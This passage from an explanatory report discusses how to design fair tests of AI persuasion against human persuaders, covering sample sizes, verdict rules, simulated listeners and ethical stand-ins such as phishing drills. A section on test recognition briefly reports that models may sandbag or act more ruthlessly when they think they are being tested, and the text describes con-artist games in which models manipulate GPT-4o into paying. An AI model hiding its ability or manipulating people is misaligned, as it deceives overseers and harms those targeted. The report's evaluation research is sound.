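If 1,000 people get an offer and ten accept, a shift of 12.9 points among those ten raises the average of the whole group by 0.129 points. The table applies the formula to the models' immediate and later effects in the British experiments. It uses the lowest and highest take-up rates measured so far, from a Meta advertisement and a Chinese hospital:

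| Take-up | Straight after (12.9 points) | Months later (1.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 17% | 2.2 points | 0.3 points |

The calculation assumes that people who accept an offer respond like paid participants, and that the offer has no effect on people who decline. The first assumption is doubtful because the people Chen and colleagues recruited by advertisement engaged less than paid participants did. A patient asking a hospital's chatbot a question may also be much more receptive than a stranger who clicks on a political advertisement, or may have no interest in politics.

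Randomising the offer can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a canvasser gets 3% of people to stop and talk and moves them by 7.3 points, while a chatbot gets 1% to talk and moves them by 12.9. The canvasser's effect per person approached is 0.22 points and the chatbot's is 0.13, so the canvasser ranks higher even though the chatbot is more persuasive in conversation.

### How many people the test needs

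The smaller the difference, the more people it takes to detect it. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect and SD is the standard deviation of the listeners' ratings. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

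With an assumed standard deviation of 25 points, the formula simplifies to 9,800/*d*². A test needs about 390 people in each group to detect a gap of 5 points, which is roughly the models' immediate lead over debaters. It needs about 4,360 in each group to detect a gap of 1.5 points, the models' lead after several months.

About 69% of listeners in the three British attitude studies answered a second survey. At that rate, researchers would have to start with roughly 6,300 people in each group to end up with 4,360. Using professional persuaders would make this expensive. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned, 4,360 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £140,000 in pay, not counting time spent waiting for a listener.

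Adjusting for listeners' first ratings reduces the number of listeners needed. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation, and the number needed falls from 4,360 to about 1,570. Each listener can also discuss several issues, as in the British studies. This helps explain how Hackenburg and colleagues could detect a lead of 1.5 points with only 2,782 people.

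Tests that randomise the offer need far more people. With 17% take-up, detecting the immediate effect of 2.2 points takes about 2,000 people in each group. With 1% take-up, detecting 0.13 points takes about 580,000, and detecting the later effect of 0.02 points would take more than 20 million. No survey could be that large, so researchers would need outcomes that someone already records for everyone, such as donations or turnout.

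To measure the effect among people who accept, researchers could survey fewer people by sending everyone the same invitation, then randomly giving those who accept either the persuasive conversation or one on a neutral topic. Detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 2,700 people in each group. At 1% take-up, the researchers would still have to send over 540,000 invitations, but would survey only about 5,400 people. They could then multiply the result by the take-up rate to get the effect per person invited.

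### Agreeing on the verdict in advance

Both sides can claim victory if nobody has agreed what would count. A believer can point to any statistically significant lead, however small, and a sceptic can point to any result that isn't significant, even from a study too small to find anything. To prevent this, they could agree on the smallest lead that would matter and compare it with the confidence interval:

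- If the whole interval lies above that lead, the model wins.
- If the whole interval lies below the same lead for people, the people win.
- If the whole interval lies between the two, they are level.
- In any other case, the test is undecided and needs more participants.

Applied to the British results with a margin of 2 points, the rule would give all but one of these verdicts:

| Comparison | Models' lead (points) | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
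|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models against coached debaters | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 | Models win |
| Restricted models against coached debaters | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 | Level |
| Models against all human persuaders, months later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | Undecided |

With a margin of 1 point, the second result would also be undecided, so a real test would have to set the margin before collecting any data. The table only illustrates the rule, because its results are already public.

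Sceptics could also recruit and coach the human persuaders, while believers choose the model and write its prompts. Neither side could then blame a loss on how the other had chosen or prepared the competitors.

### Testing whether one ability predicts another

The argument from bad summaries assumes that a model's skill at summarising predicts its skill at persuasion and deception. Researchers could test this by giving the same models all three tasks. They could check each summary's claims against the source, measure persuasion against people as described above, and measure deception with questions that have known answers. If the best summarisers were also the best persuaders and deceivers, sceptics would have good reason to cite bad summaries.

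The test would need many models. With only six, two unrelated abilities could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8 by chance. With 20, that range would narrow to about −0.44 to 0.44.

Adding older models would be the easiest way to reach 20, but it would distort the result. A model from 2023 is worse at nearly everything than one from 2026, so mixing generations would produce a strong correlation between summarising and persuasion skill, even if the current models that are bad at summarising are good at persuading. The most informative comparison is between models released within a few months of each other, including small and open ones.

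### Simulated listeners

Recruiting thousands of people is slow, so developers sometimes use a model as the listener. In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. In another game, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without making it suspicious. OpenAI can run a thousand such conversations without putting anyone at risk.

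It isn't clear that success against GPT-4o predicts success against people. Before its safety training, o3-mini persuaded GPT-4o to pay in 79% of their MakeMePay conversations, though it took only 9% of the money available, or about $11 per payment. When GPT-4o played the con artist in an earlier round, it got a payment in 1.1% of conversations. Yet when people compared short political messages by the two models, they found GPT-4o's more persuasive. The tasks are very different, and GPT-4o may have refused to act as a con artist. Still, the test with a simulated listener ranked the two models in the opposite order from the human judges.

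Researchers should test a simulated listener before they trust it. They could run a dozen models against both people and the simulation, adjust the simulation to match the human results for half of the models, and see whether it predicts the human results for the rest. Even if it does, they should use it only to choose prompts and models for a test on people, because a persuader that optimises against a simulated listener may find quirks that no person shares.

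### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. It might hide its ability, which is why OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area in its updated framework. It might also act more ruthlessly because it thinks no real person can get hurt, as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests may have done.

Persuasion experiments have the advantage that the listener is a real person with real opinions, so the instructions are more likely than the listener to give the test away. Researchers could copy the instructions of a working campaign chatbot for half of the conversations and mention a research study in the other half. If the model persuaded fewer people when told about the study, its ordinary test scores would be too low. Finding no difference wouldn't rule this out, because the model might behave the same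 whether or not it is being tested, or it might have recognised the test both times.

### Results that arrive too late

Developers release models faster than researchers can test them on people. Chen and colleagues started their first experiment in August 2025 with the most advanced models then available, and several companies released better ones shortly afterwards. They ran a second experiment in early November, but Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month, so the comparison they published in March 2026 did not include it. A follow-up after ten months makes the delay even longer.

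Repeating the whole test for each release would be too expensive, mainly because of the human persuaders. A cheaper option is to keep one of the original models as a reference. If it beat professionals by 4.6 points, and a new model beats it by 2 points in a fresh experiment, the new model's estimated lead over professionals is 6.6 points. This estimate is less certain than either result. If each result has a margin of error of 1.5 points, the combined margin is about 2.1. This works only if the professionals haven't improved and the developer still offers the reference model unchanged.

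### What researchers can't ethically test

Ethics rules prevent experiments from causing the most serious harms, such as the loss of someone's savings. Google DeepMind explained its methods to participants after its studies, and is still working out how to test manipulation ethically when the subject is a deeply held personal belief. Researchers can use substitutes for these harms, but each has limitations.

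Researchers can raise the stakes safely by having participants earn a sizeable sum over several hours of work, instead of giving them a bonus, and then letting a persuader try to talk them into a bad investment. The researchers would refund any losses at the end. Participants couldn't know this beforehand, so an ethics board would have to approve the deception.

Advance consent can restore some of the surprise. Volunteers could agree to receive a few false messages or calls over the next six months, without knowing when or on what subject. They would probably be more careful than usual for the first week or two and then forget about the study. Researchers would still have to exclude people who are already in distress.

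Security testing offers a realistic human baseline. Many companies already pay specialists to send their staff fake phishing emails or call them under a pretext. A company could randomly assign employees to a specialist or a model, with the same rules and the same target, and count how many reveal a password. This would compare the model with skilled deceivers doing their normal job, which no published comparison described so far has done. The main drawback is that the results would be less general, because a worried employee can ask a colleague or the IT department for advice, while a lonely person texting a fraudster at night often can't.

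For harms that no experiment can reproduce, better records would help. AI companies and dating platforms can sometimes see how many people a fraudulent operation contacted and how many paid. If they published both numbers for operations run by people and by models, researchers could compare success rates instead of counting victims. The comparison would not be fair, because criminals would choose their own targets and methods, but it would cover real losses.
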